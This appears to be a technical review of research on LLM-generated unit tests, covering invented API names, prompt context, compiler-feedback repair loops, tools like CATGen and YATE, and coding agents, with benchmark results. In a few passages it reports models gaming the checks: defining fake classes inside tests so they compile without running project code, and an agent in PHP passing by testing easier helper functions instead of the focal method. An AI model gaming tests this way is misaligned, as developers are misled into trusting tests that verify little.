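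Suppose that a prompt contains the code of `InvoiceService` but not of `TaxTable`. The model has written `TaxTable taxes =` and now needs a value. The probabilities of the possible continuations might be:

| Continuation | Probability | Compiles |
|---|---|---|
| `new TaxTable(...)` | 70% | No |
| `TaxTable.builder()...` | 15% | No |
| `TaxTable.of(...)` | 10% | Yes |
| Something else | 5% | No |

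All three named forms are common in Java, so each looks reasonable to a reader who does not know the project. Always picking the most likely continuation would produce the constructor every time, while random sampling would produce the right form in about one attempt in ten. Retrying helps little when the model assigns a high probability to a wrong name. This would fit the experiment by Cabral and colleagues, in which the suites for a class usually all compiled or all failed.

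The `Occurrences` error probably arose in a similar way. In the excerpt that Le Quang and colleagues print, the focal function creates a `Result` without naming its field and contains a variable called `occurrences`. A capitalized `Occurrences` was therefore a reasonable guess for a field that other code should be able to read, but the model did not receive the definition of `Result`, where the field name starts with a lowercase letter.

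Models also invent names in public libraries. Le Quang and colleagues give the example of `assert.NotError` in Testify, a popular Go testing library. The real function is `assert.NoError`, but the invented name follows the pattern of other Testify functions, such as `NotNil` and `NotEmpty`. In Julia, models sometimes called `len`, as in Python, instead of `length`.

Wrong names also come from outdated training data. Lee, Song and colleagues (2025) note in their survey, *Hallucination by Code Generation LLMs*, that public repositories often contain old or incomplete documentation. A model can learn a method from this documentation and call it in a project whose version of the library no longer includes that method.

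The survey also lists missing knowledge of a project's own code as a major cause. In an experiment it describes, Eghbali and Pradel had models complete five functions from each of ten open-source projects. In 44% of the completions, the model used at least one API incorrectly. The experiment covered general code rather than unit tests, and the 44% includes wrong uses of real functions as well as invented names.

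## Giving the model information about the project

A model is less likely to invent a name if the prompt contains the real one. Many test-writing tools therefore add project context to the prompt. Their developers have to choose what to add, because a large project does not fit into a prompt and irrelevant code can make the answer worse.

### Five kinds of project context

Suppose that a model has to test `totalWithTax` from the invoice example, and that the method looks like this:

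```java
public Money totalWithTax(String customerId, Money amount)
        throws UnknownCustomerException {
    Customer customer = customers.find(customerId);
    return amount.times(taxes.factorFor(customer.region()));
}
```

The method alone shows its parameters, return type and exception, but not how to create an `InvoiceService`. Five kinds of context can supply some of the missing facts.

The whole file, `InvoiceService.java`, also contains the import lines, the field types, and the constructor, but it doesn't show how to create the three objects that the constructor takes.

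**Definitions found by static analysis.** Static analysis examines code without running it. Le Quang and colleagues use a language server, the software that lets a code editor jump to a definition. The server looks up the types of the method's parameters, the functions it calls, and the names in its conditions. For `totalWithTax`, this would give the declarations of `Money`, `CustomerStore`, `TaxTable` and `Customer`. It would miss `AuditLog` and `InMemoryCustomerStore`, which the test needs to create the service, because `totalWithTax` names neither.

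**Retrieved code.** A search program splits the project into short pieces and selects those most similar to the focal method. Le Quang and colleagues use pieces of 50 lines, each starting five lines after the previous one, and add the ten best matches to the prompt. They tried two ways of measuring similarity. The first, BM25, adds up a score for each word that a piece shares with the focal method:

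word score = rarity × 2.5*f* ÷ (*f* + 1.5 × (0.25 + 0.75 × *L*))

Here *f* is the number of times the word occurs in the piece, and *L* is the length of the piece divided by the average length. In a piece of average length, a word's score equals its rarity if it occurs once and 1.67 times its rarity if it occurs three times. A rare word such as `UnknownCustomerException` therefore counts for more than a common one such as `return`. The second way uses a small neural network to turn each piece into a list of numbers and compares the lists, so it can match code that does similar things with different words.

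Both searches look for code that resembles `totalWithTax`, such as a method that adds tax to a credit note. That code may not show how to call `totalWithTax` or create the objects it needs.

**Example calls.** A program can instead look for code that calls the focal method. The most useful example would create every object on the spot:

```java
InvoiceService service = new InvoiceService(
    new InMemoryCustomerStore(),
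    TaxTable.of(Region.NORTH, 20),
    new AuditLog(new LogSettings()));
Money total = service.totalWithTax(id, price);
```

In many applications, however, a framework creates the service elsewhere, and the calling code contains only the last line.

**A test skeleton.** A program can write the fixed parts of the test class and leave the test methods to the model. With mocks, the skeleton might look like this, without its package and import lines:

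```java
@ExtendWith(MockitoExtension.class)
class InvoiceServiceTest {
    @Mock CustomerStore customers;
    @Mock TaxTable taxes;
    @Mock AuditLog log;
    @InjectMocks InvoiceService service;

    // the model adds the test methods here
}
```

Mockito creates the three mocks and passes them to the constructor. The model no longer needs information about how to create the real objects, but it must specify what `customers.find` and `taxes.factorFor` return.

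The table compares four of these kinds of context. Retrieved code is missing because its contents depend on what the search finds.

| Fact needed for the test | Whole file | Definitions | Full example call | Skeleton with mocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order of the constructor's arguments | Yes | No | Yes | Not needed |
| A class that implements `CustomerStore` | No | No | Yes | Not needed |
| `TaxTable.of` creates a tax table | No | Yes | Yes | Not needed |
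| `AuditLog` needs a `LogSettings` object | No | No | Yes | Not needed |

### Shorter prompts for older models

More context did not always help older models. On the SF110 projects, Siddiq and colleagues compared their original prompt, which contained the whole class, with four shorter versions. The models, all from 2023 or earlier, saw no compiler output.

| Prompt | Rest of the class | Method's description | Method's body |
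|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Full code | Yes | Yes |
| Version 1 | None | No | Yes |
| Version 2 | None | Yes | Yes |
| Version 3 | None | Yes | No |
| Version 4 | Fields and signatures | Yes | No |

Version 2 had a higher compilation rate than the original prompt for GPT-3.5-Turbo, StarCoder and Codex with the 4,000-token answer limit. For Codex with the 2,000-token limit, version 1 had the highest rate and version 2 the second highest. Siddiq and colleagues conclude that a minimal context can raise the compilation rate and saves tokens.

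Most of the original failures on SF110 were formatting mistakes. The shorter prompts may have made those mistakes less common without making the model any better at using the project's classes. That could explain this result even though the shorter prompts left out the constructor.

The models were also limited to short prompts and answers, with 8,000 tokens for both together in StarCoder and about half as many in GPT-3.5-Turbo. Newer models accept much longer prompts and follow formatting instructions more reliably, so they have less to gain from leaving out the class.

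Small models can still do worse with more context. Le Quang and colleagues varied how many pieces of retrieved code two open models received for Go. Without retrieved code, Yi-Coder 9B's tests covered 6.5% of lines. With five pieces, coverage rose to between 7.8% and 9.1%, depending on the search settings. With 15 pieces, it fell to between 5.2% and 6.3%, lower than without retrieval. Codestral 22B's tests covered 14.5% without retrieval and 16% to 19% with it, and 15 pieces did not lower coverage.

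### Whole files, retrieved code and definitions in XREPOTEST

Le Quang and colleagues also compared the kinds of context on their full benchmark of real projects, using Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GPT-OSS 120B. Each model had one attempt and received no compiler output. The table gives Claude 4.5 Sonnet's pass rate over all suites. The "Standard" context contains only the focal method and the class signature.

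| Language | Standard | BM25 search | Neural search | Whole file | Definitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rust | 12.78% | 16.00% | 17.19% | 21.16% | 13.53% |
| Go | 23.65% | 28.05% | 30.31% | 34.14% | 25.35% |
| Julia | 19.88% | 19.15% | 18.57% | 23.98% | 15.64% |
| Ruby | 6.37% | 10.37% | 11.26% | 16.30% | 7.70% |
| PHP | 26.93% | 30.03% | 31.42% | 31.42% | 26.78% |

Giving the model the whole file helped most consistently. Across the three models and five languages, it raised the pass rate in 14 of 15 cases and gave the best or joint-best result in 12. Giving it the exact definitions from the language server helped much less and sometimes lowered the pass rate, possibly because these definitions describe what the focal method uses, while the test also has to create the object that the method belongs to.

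A higher pass rate does not necessarily mean that more suites compiled. Le Quang and colleagues do not report compilation rates for the whole-file setting, but their counts of each type of failure allow an estimate for Rust and Go. For the standard setting, such estimates are within a percentage point of the published rates. The Go estimates can be slightly too low because a few type errors appeared only at run time.

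| Model and language | Compiled, standard | Compiled, whole file | Passed, standard | Passed, whole file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Rust | 41.5% | 52.6% | 12.8% | 21.2% |
| GPT-5.2, Rust | 38.8% | 50.9% | 12.2% | 17.9% |
| GPT-OSS 120B, Rust | 29.9% | 36.0% | 5.8% | 8.1% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Go | 50.9% | 60.9% | 23.7% | 34.1% |
| GPT-5.2, Go | 47.3% | 64.6% | 25.8% | 37.7% |
| GPT-OSS 120B, Go | 30.5% | 45.0% | 19.3% | 25.9% |

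Giving models the whole file raised the share of test suites that compiled by 6 to 17 percentage points, but about a third of the best model's Go suites and nearly half of its Rust suites still failed to compile.

For Claude 4.5 Sonnet on Rust, the share of compiled suites that passed also rose, from about 31% to 40%. If that share had stayed at 31%, the extra compiled suites would have raised the overall pass rate only to about 16%. Roughly 40% of the gain therefore came from more suites compiling, and the rest from compiled suites passing more often.

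The remaining errors are consistent with the model having seen only a single file. In Go, the average share of suites that used a nonexistent package fell from about 4.4% to 0.6%, probably because the file's import lines list the real packages. The definitions of a package's functions and types are usually in other files, and the share of suites that used a missing function or type from a real package hardly changed, falling from about 13% to 12%.

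In Ruby, including the whole file in the prompt led the models to test the focal method directly less often. The share of Claude 4.5 Sonnet's test suites that called it directly fell from 85.63% to 53.19%, even though the model's pass rate rose. The share also fell by 28 percentage points for GPT-5.2 and 21 for GPT-OSS. Le Quang and colleagues link this to Ruby's heavy use of code that defines methods while the program runs. With the whole file, a model can see other methods that reach the focal method indirectly, and may test those instead.

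Compilation explains almost none of Claude's higher Ruby pass rate, because more than 99% of its suites passed the syntax check in both settings.

GPT-5.2 was the exception among the 15 cases. Its Ruby pass rate fell from 25.78% to 13.04% when it was given the whole file. However, about a third of its passing suites in the standard setting executed at most one line of the focal method. Without such suites, the pass rate fell only from 16.6% to 12.6%.

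### Working calls from EvoSuite

Seed&Steer, the tool by Zhou and colleagues, gives the model example calls even when the project contains none. It takes them from EvoSuite's tests. For `totalWithTax`, EvoSuite might produce something like this:

```java
InMemoryCustomerStore store0 = new InMemoryCustomerStore();
TaxTable taxes0 = TaxTable.of(Region.NORTH, 0);
AuditLog log0 = new AuditLog(new LogSettings());
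InvoiceService service0 = new InvoiceService(store0, taxes0, log0);
service0.totalWithTax("", Money.euros(1));
```

This would be a poor test, because no customer has an empty name and the call would throw an exception. But it compiles, and it shows how to create every object. Seed&Steer then works in these steps:

1. It searches the tested class for other methods that call the focal method and copies the lines that prepare the call. It adds up to three EvoSuite tests that make the same call. If the class contains no such call, it uses up to five EvoSuite tests instead.
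2. The model receives these examples and writes only a test prefix. The tool removes any assertions and marks where they should go.
3. The tool compiles the prefix. If this fails, the model receives the errors and can correct the prefix up to five times.
4. The tool finds the branches in the focal method, and the model describes in words what triggers each one. For `if (a > 0 && b == null)`, it might write that the first argument is positive and the second is missing.
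5. The model uses the working prefix, the branch descriptions and a summary of the method's purpose to write the complete test.
6. The tool adds missing imports, then compiles and runs the test. The model can again correct errors.

The first three steps are the "seed" part, and the branch descriptions are the "steer" part. Zhou and colleagues compared the tool with ChatTester on 8,192 Java methods. All the rates below were measured after repair.

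| Version | GPT-3.5-Turbo | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| ChatTester | 85.88% | 87.21% |
| With seeds only | 95.54% | 98.03% |
| Full Seed&Steer | 92.77% | 95.80% |

Zhou and colleagues summarize the gain in compilation rate as "approximately 7%", meaning percentage points. The rate rose by 6.89 points with GPT-3.5-Turbo and by 8.59 with GPT-4o. Compilation failures fell by about half with GPT-3.5-Turbo and by two thirds with GPT-4o.

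With seeds only, Seed&Steer compiled 792 and 887 tests that had failed before. These figures have also been credited to the full tool, which gained 565 and 704. The full tool's branch descriptions lead the model to write more ambitious tests, which compile slightly less often but cover more code. With GPT-4o, line coverage was 47% with seeds only and 75% with the full tool.

The gain may not come from the examples alone, because Seed&Steer also has the model repair the prefix in a separate step before it writes the rest of the test. The average also hides differences between projects. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, the full tool reached 95.39% on JFreeChart, the source of most of the methods, but only 70.00% on Commons CSV.

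The method also worked with open models. The compilation rate rose from 77.16% to 88.77% for the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Coder and from 75.13% to 84.42% for the 7-billion-parameter version. Running EvoSuite adds a few seconds per method, but it requires Java 8, which was released in 2014. A project that uses a newer version of Java would need a different source of working calls.

### Test skeletons and automatic corrections

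Chen and colleagues presented CATGen in July 2026 after trying to use generated tests in industrial Java projects. CATGen gives the model less to write and corrects the output without calling the model again.

CATGen first collects five kinds of information:

- the fields, constructors, imports and public methods of the tested class
- the focal method's code and types
- the signatures and code of the methods it calls
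- the project's testing library
- its mocking library

It finds the two libraries in the project's build files, so it knows whether to use JUnit 4 or JUnit 5.

A program then builds a skeleton like the one for `InvoiceService`. In one example, the focal method `postForEntry` sends a request through a `RestTemplate` object. The skeleton contains the imports, the tested service, a mock of the `RestTemplate` object, and methods that prepare and clean up each test. The model only has to write the test methods.

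In a pilot study, models, even GPT-4, often changed or dropped parts of the skeleton when it was in the prompt. Chen and colleagues therefore place the skeleton at the start of the model's answer, and the model continues from there.

CATGen then applies eight fixed rules to the test. For example, it adds an import if only one class matches, corrects JUnit annotations, and adjusts calls to the real method signatures. It also writes extra tests for cases such as missing values.

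The table shows the share of test methods that compiled. The nine models were open and had 7 to 33 billion parameters. "Best other tool" means the best of five tools that use language models, which was RATester each time.

| Code and model | CATGen | Best other tool | EvoSuite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private projects, average of nine models | 91.8% | 67.1% | 75.8% |
| Private projects, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 95.6% | 80.5% | 75.8% |
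| Defects4J, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 92.4% | 79.9% | 98.2% |

CATGen helped weak models most. With Llama 3.1 8B, 82.7% of CATGen's test methods compiled on the private projects, compared with 22.4% for the best other tool.

Chen and colleagues then removed parts of CATGen to see what each one contributed, using Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on the private projects:

| Version | Compilation rate |
|---|---|
| Full CATGen | 95.6% |
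| Without the extra tests | 93.7% |
| Without the skeleton | 92.6% |
| Without the automatic corrections | 78.8% |
| Without all three | 56.7% |

The automatic corrections mattered most for compilation. Removing the skeleton lowered the compilation rate by only 3 percentage points, although line coverage fell by 16. Removing all three parts lowered the compilation rate by 39 points, far more than the 22-point sum of the separate losses. The parts probably overlap, since the corrections can still add the missing imports and annotations when there is no skeleton. A skeleton might therefore help more in a tool that does not correct its tests.

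No version removed only the collected project information, so the experiment does not show how much that information contributed.

CATGen's corrections also worked on tests from other tools. Chen and colleagues took the uncorrected tests from ChatTester, ChatUniTest and HITS and applied CATGen's rules instead of each tool's own repair step, which uses a language model. Compilation rates were 80% to 85% with CATGen's rules and 68% to 73% with the tools' own repair.

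Some of these rules can make a test compile by making it check less. One removes references that the program cannot match to real code, and another adds a default assertion if none is left. Such a test still counts as a success in the compilation rate. On the private projects, CATGen's average pass rate was 54.6% of all generated test methods, much lower than its compilation rate.

### Build settings and stand-ins in C and C++

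A C++ test can use all the right names and still fail because of the project's build settings. *CITYWALK* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from the XML library tinyxml2. GPT-4o wrote a test with GoogleTest, a popular C++ testing library that the project's build settings did not include.

CITYWALK reads the build files to find the project's libraries and C++ version. It then follows the tested file's `#include` lines through two layers of files and extracts the definitions that the focal method depends on. It also searches the documentation and looks for calls that match the focal method's name and parameter types.

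The prompt also contains ten guidelines for C++ tests. Zhang and colleagues wrote them after examining more than 1,000 failed tests by GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. Undefined symbols were the most common compilation error, at about 38% of those they list. The guidelines include a reminder that GoogleTest's mocking library can replace only virtual methods (those a derived class can override). GPT-4o had written code to mock non-virtual methods of a class called `Node`.

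Zhang and colleagues tested CITYWALK with GPT-4o on 1,288 focal methods from ten open-source C++ projects. It had a higher compilation rate than all seven models and tools they compared it with. The lead may be smaller on other projects because the guidelines came from failures on these ten. CITYWALK also uses the model to try once to repair remaining compilation errors, then deletes any tests that still do not compile, which may have enlarged the lead.

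Tests in C can also fail after compilation, when a linker combines the compiled files into one program. Every function that the program calls must have exactly one definition. A test of one firmware function may therefore need stand-ins for functions that control hardware. Linking fails if a stand-in is missing, and it can also fail if the model writes one that already exists in a test library, because the function then has two definitions.

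*Library-Aware Doubles and Iterative Repair for Large Language Model-Generated Unit Tests* describes a system that handles this for openSIL, the firmware library maintained by the chip maker AMD. It uses three OpenAI models from 2025: GPT-4.1-mini, o4-mini and o3. The system first searches for existing stand-ins and the `#include` lines they need. It also keeps a list of functions that the model must not redefine.

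If no stand-in exists, the model writes one. A stand-in for a function that the focal function calls in another module has enough behavior for the test to reach the intended code. Other functions in the tested file may be needed only for linking, so their stand-ins do almost nothing.

Tests for 73 of 76 functions (96%) compiled and linked after up to ten rounds of repair, although a breakdown by function type adds up to 76 successes.

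The researchers also ran the system on 48 functions with and without the search for existing code. Tests for all 48 compiled both times, so in this experiment compiler and linker messages were enough to correct the tests without examples from the project. Average line coverage was slightly lower with the search (94.7%) than without it (98.8%). For the eight largest functions, the median number of repair rounds rose from 6 to 9.5.

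## Repairing tests with compiler feedback, and agents that run the build

Compiler messages show which lines are wrong, and some also give the correct types. A model that receives these messages can repair many of its tests. With models from 2024, about a fifth of the tests still did not compile after up to five rounds of repair. Coding agents, which can also read the project's files and run the build as often as they need, leave far fewer tests that do not compile.

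### A repair loop, step by step

Suppose that a model sees the code of `InvoiceService` but no other file, and writes this test:

```java
@Test
void addsTheRegionalTax() {
    CustomerStore customers = new CustomerStore();
    TaxTable taxes = new TaxTable(Region.NORTH, 20);
    AuditLog log = new AuditLog();
    InvoiceService service = new InvoiceService(customers, taxes, log);
    Money total = service.totalWithTax("C7", Money.euros(100));
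    assertEquals(Money.euros(120), total);
}
```

A tool adds the imports, compiles the test, returns any errors to the model and asks for a corrected version. The loop might go like this:

| Round | Result returned to the model | Change to the test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `CustomerStore` is abstract, the `TaxTable` constructor is private, and the `AuditLog` constructor requires a `LogSettings` object | Uses `new SimpleCustomerStore()`, `TaxTable.of(Region.NORTH, 20)` and `new AuditLog(new LogSettings())` |
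| 2 | The compiler cannot find `SimpleCustomerStore` | Uses `new InMemoryCustomerStore()` |
| 3 | The test must catch or declare `UnknownCustomerException` | Adds `throws UnknownCustomerException` |
| 4 | The test compiles but throws `UnknownCustomerException` when it runs | Adds customer `C7` to the store |

After the fourth change, the test passes.

Of the three errors in the first round, only the `AuditLog` message shows a fix. It lists the argument that the constructor requires, so the model can copy it. The model has to guess the other two fixes. It guesses `TaxTable.of` correctly because many Java classes have a similar method, but it invents a class to replace `CustomerStore`. To find `InMemoryCustomerStore`, it needs a lucky guess or a tool that searches the project.

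The third error was there from the start, but the Java compiler normally checks for unhandled exceptions only after resolving names and types, so its first list of errors can be incomplete.

The limit on the number of rounds also affects the result. With a limit of two rounds, this test would count as a compilation failure. With three it would compile but fail, and with four it would be valid.

### Five rounds of repair on 393 Java classes

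Konstantinou and colleagues used a simple loop of this kind in their 2026 study of six Java projects, which covered all 393 classes and three models from 2024. They gave each model the full code of the class under test and returned error messages up to five times. They first requested tests for each whole class, then separately for each of the 3,657 methods. The table shows shares of all the individual tests the models generated.

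| Model | Compiled, by class | Compiled, by method | Passed, by class | Passed, by method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 88.64% | 84.34% | 50.53% | 53.40% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 82.47% | 83.02% | 61.87% | 65.57% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.56% | 79.14% | 55.55% | 57.30% |
| Average | 78.89% | 82.17% | 55.98% | 58.76% |

The paper gives 59.42% for the last average, but the three rates above it average 58.76%.

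About one test in five still did not compile after repair, and another 23% compiled but failed when run. Konstantinou and colleagues attribute most of these run-time failures to wrong expected values and some to badly configured mocks.

The paper does not give compilation rates for the first attempts, so it is unclear how many tests the loop repaired.

Asking for tests for one method at a time helped Llama considerably but slightly lowered GPT-4o-mini's compilation rate. It also led GPT-4o-mini to write almost four times as many tests, which raised line coverage from 33.53% to 49.95%.

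Some repairs made matters worse because the model added a class instead of correcting the test. Suppose that it responds to the private `TaxTable` constructor by defining a new class called `TaxTable` inside the test:

```java
static class TaxTable {
    TaxTable(Region region, int percent) { }
}
```

The line `new TaxTable(Region.NORTH, 20)` now compiles, because Java uses the definition inside the test. But `InvoiceService` still requires the project's `TaxTable`, and the compiler rejects the new one as a different type. If the model also wrote its own `InvoiceService`, the test could compile and pass without running any of the project's code.

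With the plain loop, 3.98% of the generated files contained extra classes or interfaces. Some were harmless helpers, and between 10% and 30% of the extra classes were empty.

Konstantinou and colleagues also ran four published tools on the same classes with GPT-4o-mini. HITS and SymPrompt divide a method into parts or paths and request tests for each one. CoverUp gives the model the lines its tests have missed, and TestSpark gives it the code of parent classes. All four also repair their tests. The tools' developers had evaluated them with older models.

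The plain loop, applied to one method at a time, covered more lines (49.95%) than any of the four tools (23.65% to 42.43%). HITS came closest but made about twice as many requests to the model as the loop did. With newer models, the tools' extra planning no longer gave them an advantage over a simple prompt and a repair loop.

### Fixed rules and searches of the project

Fixed rules like those in CATGen take little compute and give the same result every time, but they work only when the error has a mechanical fix. In the invoice example, a rule could add `throws UnknownCustomerException`, but it could not determine that the test needs a customer called `C7`.

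TestART, a tool from 2024, combines rules with further requests to the model. Konstantinou and colleagues report that TestART has five templates for common compilation problems. They could not include it in their experiments because it does not support JUnit 5, which their projects use. Fixed rules generally have this weakness, because someone has to update them whenever a library changes.

Their own tool, YATE, uses rules for the simplest errors and searches the project for information about the others. It starts with problems that affect the whole file:

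1. It finds missing imports in the project and adds them. It also checks whether each imported class exists.
2. It collects the constructors of the classes that the test creates. For an interface or abstract class, it looks for classes that the test could use instead. The model receives this information and corrects the test.
3. It checks the method calls in the test. If a method does not exist, YATE informs the model. If the test calls a real method incorrectly, the model receives its signature.
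4. If errors remain, YATE adds the code of methods in other classes that the code under test calls.

If the test still does not compile after one of these steps, the model also receives the complete list of errors.

The paper shows why the second step is necessary with `Pay`, a class from a library for the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. One of its constructors takes two strings, a boolean, a `ProxyAuth` object and a `SignatureGenerator`. `ProxyAuth` and `SignatureGenerator` are defined in other packages, and `SignatureGenerator` is an interface. A model given only `Pay` is unlikely to create these two objects correctly, and an error message may not name a class that implements the interface.

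On the same 393 classes, with GPT-4o-mini, 94.60% of YATE's tests for whole classes compiled, about half as many failures per 100 tests as with the plain loop. For tests of single methods, YATE raised the compilation rate from 84.34% to 90.02%. The plain loop also corrected imports by rule, so the gain probably came from YATE's other steps.

The benefit varied by project. For whole classes in Event-ruler, a library from Amazon Web Services, the compilation rate rose from 77.66% to 95.09%. In the chess library Chesslib, where 98.39% of tests already compiled, the rate fell by about one percentage point.

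YATE's pass rate for whole classes was 90.18%, compared with 50.53% for the plain loop, but better compilation explains little of this difference. Among the tests that compiled, 57% passed with the plain loop and 95% with YATE, which replaces wrong expected values with the values the code returned.

To measure the effect of the compilation steps, Konstantinou and colleagues replaced them with the plain loop and left the rest of YATE unchanged. Line coverage fell from 60.71% to 47.63%, and the mutation score fell from 41.39% to 30.94%. The paper also reports that branch coverage fell from 51.06% to 31.76%, but the 51.06% matches YATE's result for single methods. The paper's other tables give 44.27% for whole classes, so the real drop was probably about 13 percentage points instead of 19.

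YATE also made more requests to the model, 4,296 for the 393 classes compared with about 1,500 for the plain loop. Some of the additional requests went to planning the tests and covering missed branches, but part of YATE's advantage may come from making more attempts.

For whole classes, YATE's lead in line coverage fell from 27 percentage points with GPT-4o-mini to 6 with GPT-4.1, a stronger and larger model from 2025.

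### Repairs by people and by models

*MultiFileTest* compares repairs by models with repairs by people. It has 20 projects each in Python, Java and JavaScript, and each project has 2 to 15 files and fewer than 1,600 lines of code. Eleven models received the complete code of each project and wrote a test suite for it.

In one experiment, doctoral students in computer science repaired the suites. They corrected errors that stopped a whole suite from running and single mistakes that made many tests fail, such as a missing import in Python. They did not change the tests' assertions or logic.

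In the other experiment, the model received the error messages once and had to return the entire corrected suite. The table shows results for four models from 2024 or earlier on the 20 Java projects. A suite "ran" if it compiled and started, even if some of its tests failed.

| Model | Ran, first attempt | Ran, after model repair | Line coverage, first attempt | Line coverage, after model repair | Line coverage, after human repair |
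|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 25% | 25% | 8% | 11% | 36% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 35% | 55% | 15% | 26% | 40% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 70% | 47% | 39% | 60% |
| GPT-o1 | 60% | 85% | 44% | 58% | 65% |

After the human repairs, every suite ran. The changes were small, since a few wrong lines had often made a whole suite useless. In Python, the only language with published counts, the changes averaged between 1.8 and 5.9 lines per project, depending on the model.

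One round of model repair was less reliable. Claude's fall from 75% to 70% is a difference of only one project, since there were 20 in total. But models also had to return the whole suite, so they could damage working tests. In JavaScript, GPT-o1 wrote an average of 39 tests per project at first and only 20 after repair, and the number of correct tests fell from 33 to 12.

The small open models did worse. After CodeLlama tried to repair its Python suites, the share that ran fell from 60% to 5%. It often wrote instructions for correcting the errors instead of the corrected code.

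Gemini 3.0 Pro, the strongest model overall, had less to repair. Its first Java suites covered 58% of lines. That rose to 61% when the model repaired them and 60% when people did. A model can do slightly better than the human repairers because it is allowed to change anything in the test, while they corrected only mechanical errors.

Repairing the first error often exposed another. For example, 85% of CodeLlama's JavaScript suites ran at the first attempt, but on average only 26% of the tests in a project were correct. Correcting only the errors that stopped whole suites raised this share to 28%. Also correcting mistakes shared by many tests raised it to 62%.

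Wrong expected values were the most common problem after all these repairs. Java tests also crashed on missing objects or checked for mock calls that never happened. All the suites now compiled, but for every model, at least a quarter of the Java tests in a project still failed on average.

More rounds of model repair had a similar effect. The researchers gave GPT-3.5-Turbo three rounds on ten of the Python projects. The share of suites that ran rose from 60% after the first round to 80% after the third, but the share of correct tests rose only from 31% to 34%.

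After repair, tests from stronger models also covered about as much code as EvoSuite's, which reached 55% of lines and 57% of branches in the Java projects. GPT-o1's tests covered 44% of lines and 35% of branches on the first attempt, and 58% and 54% after one round of repair. Gemini 3.0 Pro's tests covered 61% of lines and 57% of branches after repair.

### One round of repair in XREPOTEST

Le Quang and colleagues tried a repair round on their larger repositories with GPT-OSS 120B. The model wrote a test suite, received the compiler and test output, and corrected the suite once.

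| Language | Passed, before | Passed, after | Line coverage, before | Line coverage, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go | 25.9% | 52.4% | 40.0% | 62.5% |
| Rust | 8.1% | 17.3% | 6.7% | 13.5% |
| Julia | 9.5% | 34.4% | 32.1% | 44.2% |
| Ruby | 13.7% | 34.0% | 26.7% | 31.4% |
| PHP | 6.3% | 31.6% | 5.6% | 30.1% |

The rates before repair match the model's results on the full benchmark when the prompt contained the whole file, so the gains from repair were achieved with the whole file already in the prompt.

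Le Quang and colleagues do not give compilation rates after repair. In Go, at least 62.5% of the suites must have compiled, because a suite that does not compile counts as zero coverage. The earlier estimate for this model before repair was 45%. The Rust pass rate doubled, but more than 80% of suites still failed.

### An agent with access to the repository

In a more demanding trial, the same researchers compared Claude Code, a coding agent from Anthropic, with a single attempt by its underlying model. The agent could search the repository, read any file, compile and run tests, and revise its work.

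| Language | Passed, single attempt | Passed, agent | Line coverage, single attempt | Line coverage, agent | Called the focal method, single attempt | Called the focal method, agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go | 42.6% | 98.4% | 54.0% | 69.9% | 100.0% | 98.4% |
| Rust | 38.5% | 72.3% | 21.2% | 38.9% | 93.8% | 95.4% |
| Ruby | 30.0% | 78.6% | 28.8% | 41.2% | 84.3% | 68.6% |
| PHP | 48.3% | 59.8% | 50.4% | 17.1% | 98.9% | 27.6% |
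| Julia | 45.5% | 72.7% | 46.3% | 38.8% | 98.2% | 100.0% |

The single-attempt rates are much higher than on the full benchmark, where Claude 4.5 Sonnet passed 23.7% in Go and 12.8% in Rust. This is because easy functions were far more common in the trial. Agents are expensive to run, so the researchers took at most five easy and five hard functions from each repository, based on Claude 4.5 Sonnet's earlier results.

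The percentages suggest that "hard" in this selection probably meant Claude 4.5 Sonnet's suite had failed, and "easy" that it had passed. The Rust figures fit a sample of 65 functions, with 25 passes and 40 failures in the single attempt. Forty failures would be exactly five for each of the benchmark's eight Rust repositories. The same calculation gives 45 failures for the nine PHP repositories and 30 for the six Julia ones. If functions were selected this way, the selection itself fixed the single-attempt rates, and they don't measure how well the model normally performs.

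The agent's rates need a similar correction. In Rust, it passed 47 of the 65 sampled functions, or 72.3%. If it passed all 25 easy ones, it passed 22 of the 40 hard ones, or 55%. About 87% of the Rust functions in the full benchmark would count as hard, so the agent's pass rate there would be about 61% if the sampled functions are typical. That is still almost five times the model's single-attempt rate. In Go, the correction makes almost no difference because the agent failed on only one function.

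A suite has to compile before it can pass, so these pass rates mean that at least 98.4% of the agent's Go suites and 72.3% of its Rust suites compiled. Without an agent, about 51% of Claude 4.5 Sonnet's Go suites and 41% of its Rust suites compiled on the full benchmark, although that benchmark has a larger share of hard functions. Le Quang and colleagues do not say how many of the agent's failed Rust suites did not compile.

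In PHP, the agent passed more often, but only 27.6% of its suites called the focal method directly, and line coverage fell from 50.4% to 17.1%. The researchers found that it often tested helper functions or other public functions that were easier to call. An agent can therefore pass by avoiding a difficult setup, and the pass rate would not distinguish this from solving it.

### Coding agents on 240 projects

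Pasternak, Langley and colleagues (2026), in *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests?*, tested newer models on whole projects. The researchers, who work at the company Code Metal, used three coding agents:

- Claude Code with Claude Opus 5
- Codex, from OpenAI, with GPT-5.6 Sol
- Cursor with Grok 4.6

The 240 open-source projects are divided equally among Python, C++ and Rust and have up to 10,000 lines of code. Each had a working test suite written by people. The researchers removed these tests, changed names in the code to make memorized tests less useful, and told each agent to write a new suite. The agents could run the build and tests with no token limit, but had no internet access.

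On average, all three agents' suites were better than the human ones. They covered between 87% and 93% of lines, compared with 76% for the human tests. The mutation scores show how the lead changed with project size:

| Lines of code | Claude Code | Cursor | Codex | Human tests | Agents' average lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1,000 | 86.3% | 85.2% | 83.7% | 67.4% | 17.6 points |
| 1,000 to 5,000 | 81.7% | 78.6% | 73.1% | 61.6% | 16.2 points |
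| 5,000 to 10,000 | 75.2% | 64.7% | 54.6% | 56.6% | 8.3 points |

Codex fell slightly behind the human tests on the largest projects, while Claude Code kept a clear lead. The lead in line coverage did not shrink as steadily, at 12 percentage points on small projects, 18 on medium ones and 12 on large ones. In larger projects, the agents' tests still executed more of the code than the human tests, but their advantage in detecting faults was smaller.

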